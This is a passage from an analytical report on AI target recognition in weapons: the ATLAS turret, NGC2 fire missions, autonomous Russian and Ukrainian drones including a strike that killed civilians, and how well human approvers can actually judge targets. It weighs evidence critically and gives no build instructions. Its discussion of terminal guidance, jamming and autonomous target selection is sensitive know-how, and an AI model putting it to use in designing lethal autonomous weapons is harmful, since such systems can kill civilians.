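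Russell objected that an army could easily remove the approval step later. Breaking Defense added that a motor could work even a purely mechanical trigger. The palm switch is therefore good evidence of how the prototype worked, but only a weak guide to what anyone might build from the prototype.

More importantly, accounts of ATLAS differ on who decides whether an object is hostile. Reago said the software might report a person who appeared to be carrying a weapon, and the soldier would judge whether that person was a threat. Three months later, Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the Army's acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, had ordered an experimental turret using ATLAS for live firing in June 2020. That article described ATLAS as designed to determine whether potential targets were hostile. Reago's account is more credible because his laboratory was building the software and because Dawne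 Deaver, who led the project in 2020, likewise told C4ISRNET that soldiers would make the final decision on whether a target was a threat.

In 2019 the engineers spoke of "objects of interest" and had to stop themselves from saying "target", but in the 2020 reports the software detects "threats" and the screen shows "valid targets". Those words may be the reporters' own, but a soldier who thinks of the pictures in the column as threats or valid targets has accepted part of the judgement before looking through the sight.

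### Three targets in the time of one

The Army's main claim for ATLAS, made in Thompson's caption and in a video shown at Aberdeen, is that a crew can engage three targets in the time it normally takes to engage one. When reporters asked how much faster ATLAS was than a traditional crew, officials declined to answer. The claimed speed is the same as the minimum the Army asked for in 2019, so it is hard to tell whether it was measured or is the original goal restated.

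By then 40 soldiers had tried the system, according to C4ISRNET, or 44, according to Breaking Defense. Most used a virtual-reality copy of the screen and controls, and none had fired live ammunition with the system. The Army was collecting their opinions of the interface, which is sensible early on but does not test accuracy.

The caption does not give the number of crews or engagements the claim covers, when timing began, or how many shots would have hit. Neither news report gives figures for missed or false targets. A useful comparison would show the same scenes, including some with civilian vehicles, to crews with and without ATLAS, and record wrong targets as well as time taken.

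The claim also limits the time available for the final look through the sight. If an engagement by hand takes *T* seconds, engaging three targets in that time leaves the operator at most *T*/3 for each, including the time to look at it. Suppose a crew working by hand needs 15 seconds per target (an invented figure). The operator then has five seconds for each of the three targets. If the gunner used to study the object for four seconds and the operator still does, one second remains for everything else. If the gunner used to study it for six seconds, the operator cannot reach the claimed rate without looking for less time. ATLAS can search for the second target while the operator deals with the first, but the operator can examine only one object at a time.

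The claim could still be true. If a crew spends most of an engagement searching, turning the turret and setting switches, the software could save a great deal of time without shortening the operator's final look at the target. Outsiders could check this only if the Army published how long operators looked at each target with and without ATLAS.

### The Abrams in 2022 and the state of ATLAS now

At the demonstration, officials expected live firing within a month and a decision on the project's future soon afterwards. That schedule already put live firing some months after the date in Jette's order. ATLAS next appeared in public on an Abrams tank. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* (2023) published Army photographs taken on 5 November 2022 during Project Convergence 2022, a five-week exercise in California. They show the ATLAS sensor on a rotating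 base on the turret. The tank also carried equipment that uses lasers to simulate shots and score hits.

This was a harder setting than the range at Aberdeen because soldiers were fighting other soldiers who were trying not to be found. It also suited measurement, since the laser equipment scores simulated hits. But the Army's captions list only the functions it tested, which were finding, tracking and reporting targets, and give no results.

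This appears to be the last ATLAS trial that the Army has publicised. The research behind it continued, and in 2025 Lafontaine described work to put aided target recognition on small drones. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reported in October 2026 that the same Army research centre had adapted the software with an operational unit and was preparing a flight test in Arizona. ATLAS seems to have become a source of technology for other projects, at least for now, and there is no sign that the Army has issued it to tank crews.

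The Abrams may get similar software through a sight upgrade. The U.S. Army's *Supporting maneuver through acquisition* describes plans to fit the tank with a third-generation infrared sight, which gives sharper images at longer range and through fog and smoke. The Army expects AI to process those images. If the sight comes first, the Army could add target recognition later as a software update. This would probably attract less attention than a new turret, but it could change the crew's work just as much.

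### Target recognition on the Bradley and the AMPV

BAE Systems, which makes the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV), has developed its own aided target recognition software. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reported that BAE would show it at two Army exercises beginning in January 2026, one with Bradleys at Fort Hood in Texas and one with AMPVs. The Army had not bought the software.

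For years the American military trained its target classification models on pictures taken from above by drones and satellites. A Bradley's crew sees the world from the side, where a tank has a different outline and is often hidden behind a bank or a hedge. Don Widener, a chief technology officer at BAE, said the models needed retraining for this view, and BAE produces training images for it with a battlefield simulator. A simulator can quickly supply thousands of side views, but a detector that Fokkinga and colleagues trained only on computer-rendered images did far worse on real photographs than one trained on a few real examples. It is unclear from the article about BAE whether the company also uses real images, which could make a large difference to how well its software works in the field.

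Widener also claimed, without giving figures, that soldiers with the software "always" beat soldiers without it. Such a comparison would be the right test, but its result would depend on how many harmless objects were in the scene and whether the testers counted attacks on them.

Neither the Army nor BAE appears to have published results from the two exercises. In March, BAE Systems (2026) announced a partnership with the company Scale AI and said it wanted to deploy aided target recognition, but it reported no trial. In April, BAE delivered two prototypes of a more heavily armed AMPV with a remotely controlled 30 mm turret. Charter97's *Армия США испытала новую боевую машину с системами борьбы с дронами* (2026), a Russian-language article drawing on Army Recognition, reports that the Army has since tested them in the field, including with live fire. The vehicles can share target data, which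 BAE says helps crews identify targets. The article doesn't mention target-recognition software, so these firings are not evidence about it.

If vehicles shared data, a wrong label on one gunner's screen could reach several crews, and a second crew might mistake the repeated report for independent confirmation. Comparing separate views of an object would help catch errors, but only if each vehicle's own sensors had seen it.

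### Ivy Sting 2 and fire orders over a network

In ATLAS, the person who fires can look through the gun's sight. At Ivy Sting 2, a US Army exercise in November 2025, the label came from a drone, and artillery some distance away fired the shot. The 4th Infantry Division ran the exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, to test Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype network that connects sensors, headquarters and weapons.

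ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a press release from the arms company Anduril, describes the sequence:

1. A Ghost-X drone sent live video to the network.
2. Models running on software from a company called Striveworks searched the video and labelled T-72 tanks.
3. Another Striveworks program, Sky Saber, took the label and marked the tank as hostile.
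4. The network passed the information to soldiers coordinating artillery, who reviewed it and decided to strike.
5. After the shells landed, the same models compared images from before and after to check for a hit.

Anduril calls the tanks "enemy" T-72s. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called them "hulks", old range vehicles that soldiers use for target practice. The U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of his call with reporters, shows how narrow the test was. His soldiers and their industry partners had spent the previous week training the models on those hulks. The models then had to recognise one target, and the soldiers already had a fair idea where it was. Ellis wanted later exercises to make the software distinguish between several targets.

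The exercise therefore showed that a label could start a fire mission, the order that tells artillery what to shoot at. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reported that three guns took part, up from one in the first exercise, along with six command posts. This was progress for the network, but it shows very little about how well the models would recognise a tank they had not practised on the week before. Ellis told reporters that the software made the division faster but that he could not say by how much.

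The ATLAS engineers insisted that the soldier would decide whether an object was hostile. In step three at Ivy Sting 2, software made that judgement from the object's label before the soldiers coordinating the guns reviewed the target. This did no harm on the range, because every hulk was a target. In a war where both sides use T-72s, a rule that classes every T-72 as hostile would mark friendly tanks for attack. The soldiers can still reject the target, but they have to overturn a judgement that ATLAS would have left to them.

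A reporter asked whether people still always had eyes on the target before the decision to fire. Ellis answered yes, "today", and described people watching a video feed that the model helped them search. This was apparently the same drone video that the classifier processed, so smoke or a poor angle that caused the model to make an error could also mislead the people watching. An ATLAS gunner would have a second view through the gun's sight. The division also had an observer on a hill who could have checked the target independently, but neither Ellis nor Anduril described him confirming the software's labels.

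The check after the strike has a similar weakness. If the models misclassify a tractor as a tank and the shells destroy it, a comparison of the two images may correctly show a hit without revealing that the target was a tractor. An observer on the ground or a different sensor would be a better way to find out.

Joseph Welch, the official leading NGC2, argued on the same call that false targets are a minor problem, because soldiers can quickly reject them and no longer have to search everywhere. That is a fair argument about false targets that soldiers recognise, but the dangerous ones are those they accept. Welch added that soldiers' responses to the software's recommendations also serve as training for the models. Rejections could improve the software quickly. But an approval shows only that a soldier believed the label, so if nobody later examines the target, a wrong label could enter the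 training data as correct.

The network grew quickly after that. At Ivy Sting 5, according to ASDNews (2026), a special operations unit identified a target, software proposed ways of attacking it, a commander chose one, and the network passed the target to a Marine Corps rocket launcher without anyone having to retype anything. Anduril claimed that the process took minutes instead of hours. A February briefing on autonomy (U.S. Army, 2026) lists a team whose tasks include target identification and "automated call-for-fire". *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (U.S. Army) reports wider use of aided target recognition in a later exercise involving the division.

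The Army then tried the network against a dedicated opposing force at Fort Irwin in California. In U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, Ellis called the network "functional but not optimized", and the division planned to spend another year refining how it fights with the system. He was assessing the whole network, so his comment doesn't show how well target recognition worked.

CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports a similar claim about a different system, made in Morocco in May 2026. An American officer said that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier had taken three minutes with software from Palantir. A person approved the target and ordered artillery to fire. Much of the time saved in such cases comes from passing information between headquarters without retyping it, and there is little reason to object to that. But the comparison doesn't show how long the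 approving officer examined the target, or whether that time had also become shorter.

### Smaller crews

The US Army plans to replace the Bradley with the XM30. In 2023 an Army official told Popular Science that the first XM30s would have target recognition and advanced fire control to ease the work of a two-person crew, one fewer than the Bradley's (*The Army’s next armored troop transport will have AI target recognition*). The XM30 would carry a 50 mm gun in a remotely controlled turret, so its layout would resemble that of the ATLAS test vehicle. Two teams are designing prototypes, one led by General Dynamics and the other by American Rheinmetall, the US arm of a German arms maker.

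Before that, NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), a US Navy laboratory, had described a neural network that finds and tracks objects in video from a turret's cameras, for fire control in the Army's next combat vehicles. The team removed parts of the network and made its calculations less precise so that it would run fast enough on a small computer. Such changes can also change the errors a network makes, so the Army would have to test the reduced version that goes into the vehicle. The laboratory called its first results encouraging but gave no figures.

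In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, published a review of ten military AI projects. Vesti.ru's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, a Russian state-media account of the review, lists the XM30 among the ten and describes AI sensors that would search for and track enemy drones. Drones are in one respect easier to classify than ground vehicles, because fewer civilian objects in the air look like them, but friendly drones and birds remain a problem.

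According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor their system after it entered service. KJZZ doesn't attribute these answers to particular projects, so they may or may not apply to the XM30. The uncertainty about monitoring is worrying for any classifier, because its error rates can change with the season, the landscape and the enemy's vehicles.

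The Israeli company Elbit Systems has also worked towards smaller crews for combat vehicles, and in 2019 it demonstrated an M113 fitted with its technologies for this purpose. Roque, in *Elbit, BAE Systems combining forces in US combat vehicle arena*, reports that BAE later formed a partnership with Elbit on ground combat vehicle capabilities and thought it could strengthen proposals for the Bradley's replacement. The Israeli and US programmes are therefore partly connected, and a design that succeeds in one may well appear in the other. The demonstrator shows what Elbit wanted to sell and is not evidence that an army has adopted it.

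Breaking Defense's 2020 article contrasts American wariness about unsupervised weapons with the attitudes of Russia and China. It names no Russian or Chinese vehicle as an example, and official attitudes reveal little about how a particular turret works.

A smaller crew can reduce human control even when a human still approves each shot. If one member of a two-person crew is driving, the other has to search, read the labels, choose a target, check it and fire. The software may make that possible, but it can't provide the independent check of a second soldier who has looked at the target, because the operator is already relying on it. Designers could restore some of that protection by having the driver confirm a target when the vehicle is stationary, or by sending the sight's picture to someone outside the vehicle.

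The table shows what each design does to the human steps, as far as its makers and users have described them.

| Design | Keeps | Shortens | Removes or hands to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Choosing a target, judging whether it is hostile, the final look and the trigger | Searching, turning the gun and selecting ammunition | The commander's separate confirmation, if one operator does both jobs |
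| BAE's software on the Bradley and AMPV | The crew's use of the software's detections; BAE has not described the firing sequence | Searching and recognising | No human step that BAE has named |
| NGC2 at Ivy Sting 2 | Reviewing the target and deciding to strike | Searching the video, passing the target to the guns and assessing damage | Marking the target as hostile and starting the fire mission |
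| NGC2 at Ivy Sting 5 | Identifying the target and choosing how to attack it | Passing the target between services | Retyping data and drawing up the first list of options |
| XM30, as planned | A crew of two; the Army's 2023 statement does not set out who confirms a target | Searching and aiming | One of the Bradley's three crew positions |
| Elbit's M113 demonstrator | A crew, in smaller numbers | Work that the added technology takes over | One or more crew positions, depending on the vehicle |

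## Ground robots and drones that lose contact with their operator

The operator of an uncrewed vehicle sees through a video link and fires through a command link. Once those links fail, only the software on the vehicle can distinguish a tank from a tractor. A tank crew that loses radio contact with headquarters can still look through the sight, doubt the software's label for a target and hold fire, but an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to do this.

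### Why broken links move recognition onto the vehicle

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone receives, so that the drone can no longer pick out its operator's signal. Hills, buildings and distance can also break the link between them. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls this link a "tether" and describes it as the critical weakness that drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats share.

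An attack drone can also lose its link during its final dive, when the ground comes between it and its operator. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses contact 300 metres from a truck is about 11 seconds from impact, and the truck can move a long way in that time. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers the drone over this last stretch. If the software can keep the truck in view, jamming the link no longer protects the truck.

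Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but Bondar points out in an earlier study, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), that the cable adds weight and cuts range and payload. A drone can also fly to a fixed point by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, as the Ukrainian researchers at Molfar Intelligence Institute note in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026). This method is enough to hit a fuel depot, but to hit a truck that has moved since the drone took off, the drone needs an onboard system that can find trucks.

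A ground robot has less need than a drone to act without its operator, because it can stop when the link fails and wait for it to return. The enemy may destroy or capture the stopped robot, but no crew die with it. An army could therefore, in principle, make its robots slower to fire than its tank crews, who risk their lives if they hesitate over an unknown vehicle. The temptation to let a robot fire without its operator is greatest when it guards a position, because otherwise an enemy who jams the link can walk past it.

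### Who picks the individual target

Uncrewed weapons with recognition or tracking software divide the choice of target between person and machine in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What a person chooses | Where human selection of the individual target ends | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control with machine cues | Each target, on live video | At the order to strike | The attack normally fails |
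| Lock and follow | One object, on live video | At the lock, before the final approach | The attack continues, and nobody can call it off |
| Category and area | A type of object and a place to look for it | Before launch, because no person selects the individual object | The attack continues, because the weapon needs no link |

Remote control with AI target cues resembles the ATLAS turret, except that the operator cannot climb out of a hatch and look. A New York Times profile of Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, described AI in Ukrainian weapons as still at an early stage. According to the Bulgarian version on Dnes.bg, AI was most useful for recognising targets, for example helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest. If the cue is false, the pilot has to look again.

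The Bumblebee, a small Ukrainian quadcopter, shows how lock and follow works. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse near the Russian border where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. The Bumblebee's navigator compared the drone's video with a digital map and confirmed the building, and the pilot locked on to it and flipped a switch to hand over control. The drone dived, lost its link near the ground and hit the outer wall. A second drone filmed the impact. There is unusually direct evidence that people chose this target. According to the manufacturer's documents, the Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

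Lock and follow doesn't require a classifier. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, locks on to an object that its operator has marked. According to CSIS's April report, the standard version then follows a moving patch of high contrast without classifying it as a tank or a bus. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. Most of what is called AI in attack drones is probably closer to this than to target recognition.

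The weak point is the interval between lock and impact. After the link is lost, a bus may pull up beside the targeted truck. Smoke may also hide the truck for a moment, and the software may then lock on to a different truck, even though no one intended it to choose a target.

When people choose a category of target and an area, the individual target may not be in view when they make their last decision. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports expert claims that Ukraine's Hornet drones work this way. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as the drones found them. Brown's account describes a capability but doesn't establish who selected the target in any particular strike. The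 chair of the UN talks has made a related distinction between a group of targets that a person has chosen and a category of targets.

Once contact is lost, the choice of area has to prevent many of the mistakes that a gunner would catch by taking a final look. The same classifier can give mostly correct alerts where targets are common and mostly false ones where they are rare, and a weapon that attacks whatever it flags will also attack on the false alerts. Whoever draws the area therefore largely determines the error rate, but has to rely on information that will be out of date when the weapon arrives. At 100 km/h, a drone needs more than an hour and a half to fly 100 miles, long enough for a convoy to leave a road and a bus to enter it.

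An expert who spoke to the Ukrainian news agency UNN for *Without GPS and constant communication* thought that operators would still have to guide a drone to the target's area before it searched alone. He warned that if a drone flew 200 km by itself, a navigation error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and an estimated range of 40 to 60 km. Ukraine's defence intelligence service published details of the drone's parts in June 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the service's claim that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. The service identified one of the parts as a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run a detector on live video.

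Those parts show what the drone might be able to do, but not that it had ever picked a target. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* adds that an operator could fly it by hand over a Ukrainian mobile network, so a V2U that hit a truck that summer may well have had a pilot. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a research group in Washington, judged in the same month that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

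According to CSIS's April report, V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. Nobody could have steered the later drones remotely, though they may still have flown to preprogrammed points. The report says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object detector in the YOLO family, which makes target recognition more likely. It also says the drone recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is puzzling because YOLO detectors assign each object to a category.

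In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar treats this, her main combat example, as evidence that the drones selected their own targets and decided as a group. But drones recovered in the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the seven. Ruling that out would take records from the seven drones or a recording of their radio traffic.

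The report is more careful about swarming. It suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says this is an inference. Overall, it concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and "likely" seems right for the versions without modems.

Even if the V2U does choose its targets, it may not choose them well. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, such a drone can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers quite easily because little else looks like them. But both armies move many soldiers in civilian vehicles, which the drone would have great difficulty recognising as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

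### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a machine choosing its target involves a modified Molniya drone. On 6 July 2026 it exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an AI system had guided it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and similar accounts all draw on the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm that finding.

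Ukrainian officials and experts had several reasons for their conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage and could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the code because the Russians had not encrypted them. They said the code listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. According to Meduza's summary, an operator would program the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and the drone would pick a target there, such as a propane tank.

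The strongest evidence that the drone selected its own target is the code, which contains a list of objects to attack. A drone that flies to a fixed point might also lack an antenna, but it would have no use for such a list. Still, nobody observed the drone selecting a target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building and struck a wall, so the point of impact doesn't show which object it had selected. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and the newspaper's article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. The investigators also work for one side in the war. Autonomous selection is therefore a well-supported inference, and publishing the code would make it much stronger.

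Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said machines were deciding to strike. Vadim Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone a pre-programmed tool trained to track specific objects, according to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie*. Both descriptions can be true, because people apparently chose the gas station and the type of object, and software then chose the specific object. The area was tiny compared with the Hornet's, so people had decided much more of the outcome in advance. A better classifier wouldn't have saved the three people, because the drone killed them after failing to clear a building.

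### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine may have been the first to use weapons of this kind. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a New Scientist report of 10 June on a test about two years earlier. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed* (2026), and two Russian soldiers died.

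The claim comes from people in the Ukrainian defence industry, including the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Nobody seems to have watched the drones select targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that people flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still described the test in August with the words "if confirmed". If the account is accurate, the people who launched the drones chose only an area, and the software hardly needed to classify targets because it was set to attack everything.

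This was not normal practice. In GZERO Media's early 2025 interview *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, the interviewee said Ukrainian forces could already combine target recognition and autonomous flight in one drone, but did not let it decide whether to strike because they didn't trust the technology yet. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that systems with AI functions typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. Both accounts are consistent with a single test in 2024.

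Restrictions have since loosened. Fedorov told the New York Times in 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests, but he also campaigns for such weapons. His statement contains no data on what the software attacked or ignored.

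### Armed ground robots

Fedorov wants the same progression on the ground. He said drones, sensors and automated machine-gun turrets could replace most of the infantry at the front, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. His plan, as the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel describes it, starts with robots and turrets at the front, then moves their operators further back, and ends with weapons that carry out missions on their own. He showed reporters one armed prototype, a self-balancing robot on a single wheel. In September 2026 he launched a company to build networks of armed robots, according to C4ISRNET's *Former Ukraine defense minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026).

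These statements describe aims and a prototype, and none describes a ground robot choosing a target in combat. CSIS's July paper lists what aerial, ground and maritime drones do together in Ukraine: evacuating casualties, carrying supplies, and laying and clearing mines. Mounting a machine gun on a remotely controlled robot would add firing a weapon to those tasks, but the operator would still select the target.

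Fedorov told the Washington Post that his greatest worry was Russia building fully autonomous drones without communication links, and that Ukraine should build them first and regulate afterwards, according to Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*. This argument for moving quickly is stronger for drones than for ground robots, because a ground robot that loses contact can wait.

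Recognition is also harder near the ground, because a robot's camera may sit lower than a Bradley's sight, where grass and banks hide more of each vehicle. A turret with a full belt of ammunition can repeat a mistake, unlike an attack drone, which explodes on the first wrong object it picks. The important design choice is whether the turret keeps firing when its link fails. It remains a remotely controlled weapon if it holds fire, but if it keeps firing at whatever its software labels as enemy, people have chosen only a category of target and an area, even though an operator was controlling it a minute earlier.

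### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In CSIS's July paper, Bondar and Mande give two different answers on whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous systems. They first write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the platform itself. Directly afterwards, they say that Russia has come closest, yet call the V2U "fully autonomous". Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

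The two statements partly use different standards. Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a system takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. A V2U that starts on a route planned by people does not meet that standard, but it could still select and engage a target without further human intervention. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires only this second ability, and that is the standard that matters for human control.

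The claim that such systems are being fielded is harder to defend. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in June 2026 that both sides already used terminal guidance, but that AI which chose a target and decided to attack it was in the early stages of combat testing, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. In October, a Ukrainian interviewee told LB.ua that it was hard to speak of mass use by Russia, although Ukrainians learned of a new Russian system every two or three weeks. The interviewee admitted to not having the full picture. Meduza also reports that machine vision has worked at scale only after an operator has chosen the target.

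Ukrainian officials have reasons to make Russian weapons sound advanced, so their caution here is fairly credible. The evidence is consistent with Russia using lock and follow in large numbers and trying out weapons that probably choose their own targets, sometimes with fatal results. "Fully autonomous systems" is a fair description of some of those weapons under the usual definition, but calling them routine would be misleading. A recovered drone's memory could settle individual cases if it recorded which objects the software flagged and which one the drone steered towards.

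### Software that assigns the targets

Bondar and Mande's main argument concerns software that runs outside the drone. A program could merge reports from hundreds of sensors, pick out 50 vehicles and assign one to each of 50 drones, which would simply follow the objects they received. An inspector who examined one drone would find a lock-and-follow function and might wrongly assume that a person had chosen the target.

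They therefore want to define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", whether in a munition or in the software that commands it, that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. They argue that this follows the logic of the existing American definition, which depends on what the human does and not on what the weapon is made of. To show how important such software has become, they cite Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors for a force that uses around 400 types of drone. They expect software at this level to make autonomous decisions across the whole chain "eventually", but do not claim that Delta does so now.

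Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, partly supports this with a different argument. She examines agents built on large language models, which can plan tasks, direct sensors and interpret conflicting reports. In one of her examples, radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 mph and a camera measures it at 38, and the agent concludes that both detected the same vehicle. An officer who receives the merged data may never learn that the readings differed. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. She concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of them to merge data or manage battles where lives are at stake. Bondar and Mande, by contrast, want the United States to build this layer quickly.

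The strongest objection to the CSIS definition is that it is either unnecessary or too broad. If a program selects targets and launches attacks without a person, the existing definition covers it, as Bondar and Mande's reading implies. If a person still approves each target, the program doesn't meet the test. They also say the rules should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that plans fuel deliveries or forecasts the weather for a strike. A category that wide would add thousands of harmless programs to the dangerous ones, leaving reviewers less time for each.

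Bondar and Mande can reply that officials still picture a drone when they read the definition, so stating that software counts would change what gets reviewed. That is a good reason to clarify the rule, but not to extend it to everything that contributes to an attack. A narrower version would treat the program and the weapons it commands as a single weapon system whenever the program can choose a target and send it to the weapons without a person approving that target. This would cover the 50 drones but not the weather forecast. It would also not cover a case where an officer approves all 50 targets in a minute, and whether that officer has selected anything depends on what he could see and check in that time.

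## What the person who approves the shot can judge

An officer who approves 50 targets in a minute spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each. He complies with a rule that a person must approve every shot, but he can hardly have judged any of the targets.

An approver's contribution can be measured. In the earlier worked example, half of the alerts from a "98% accurate" system were false. If an approver rejected nine in ten false alerts and wrongly rejected one in 20 real ones, about 90% of the shots would be at real targets. If he rejected only three in ten false alerts, the share would drop to about 58%, not much better than the 50% from firing at every alert. These rejection rates are invented, and armies don't appear to have published real ones.

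An approver might let false alerts through because of automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as over-relying on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. A gunner makes an error of commission by firing at a tractor because the software labels it a tank, and an error of omission by overlooking a real tank because the software drew no box around it. People can also trust a system too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In a tank, this could mean ignoring a correct warning.

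### What an approval needs

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of human control over AI, describes control as the ability to make informed choices in enough time to influence what the system does. A gunner therefore needs time to look, a view of the target that doesn't depend on the classifier, knowledge of how the classifier errs, and the practical freedom to refuse. The design of the screen and controls affects all of these.

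| The approver needs | A design that helps | A design that hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The alert stays on the screen until someone deals with it | A countdown runs, and the gun fires or the target disappears when it ends |
| An independent view | The gun's own sight or a second sensor, with the label hidden at first | A cropped still picture with the label printed across it |
| Knowledge of errors | The next most likely label, and recent false alerts in the same area | The word "tank" and a score of 0.93 |
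| Freedom to refuse | Refusing is as quick as approving, and the refusal holds | Only a refusal needs a written reason, or the same alert returns a second later |

ATLAS gave the operator an independent view through the gun's sight, but only after it had aimed the gun and recommended ammunition. With the shot already prepared, refusing it may feel like interrupting the work.

Tweedell's slides show an experimental rifle sight whose crosshair is green when the aim is good and red when the shot would miss. The colour indicates only aim, but a tired soldier could easily read green as permission to fire.

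A refusal also has to take effect. Liu and Xu give the example of a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis. They say the system must let the doctor change the result and must then act on the change. In an army, the obstacle may be outside the software. If a commander praises crews for the number of targets they engage per hour, a gunner with a working "reject" button may still hesitate to press it.

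A gunner who only approves shots may also know less about his surroundings. When he searches for targets himself, he learns where the farm is and which vehicles have been parked there all morning, but he may not if he waits for pictures to appear. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when other people still hold them responsible for the outcome.

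### Gunners with an imperfect aid

The most relevant experiment on gunners is fairly old. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, put 24 university students in a simulated tank for the US Army Research Laboratory. In each 15-minute run, the tank passed ten enemies and ten civilians. The students had to shoot the enemies and report the civilians aloud while operating a ground robot and answering questions like those a crewmate might ask.

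A simulated target-recognition aid indicated the direction of possible enemies with a dot on the screen and a vibration on a belt. It never pointed out civilians. It alerted half of the students to all ten enemies but also gave them eight false alerts. It gave the other half no false alerts but alerted them to only two of the ten enemies. Both versions were right in 12 of 20 events, so a tester could truthfully describe either as "60% reliable".

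| Robot task | Enemies found, false-alarm-prone aid | Enemies found, miss-prone aid | Civilians noticed, false-alarm-prone aid | Civilians noticed, miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the robot's video | 78% | 61% | 33% | 58% |
| Supervising it and checking its images | 55% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Driving it by remote control | 64% | 50% | 32% | 41% |

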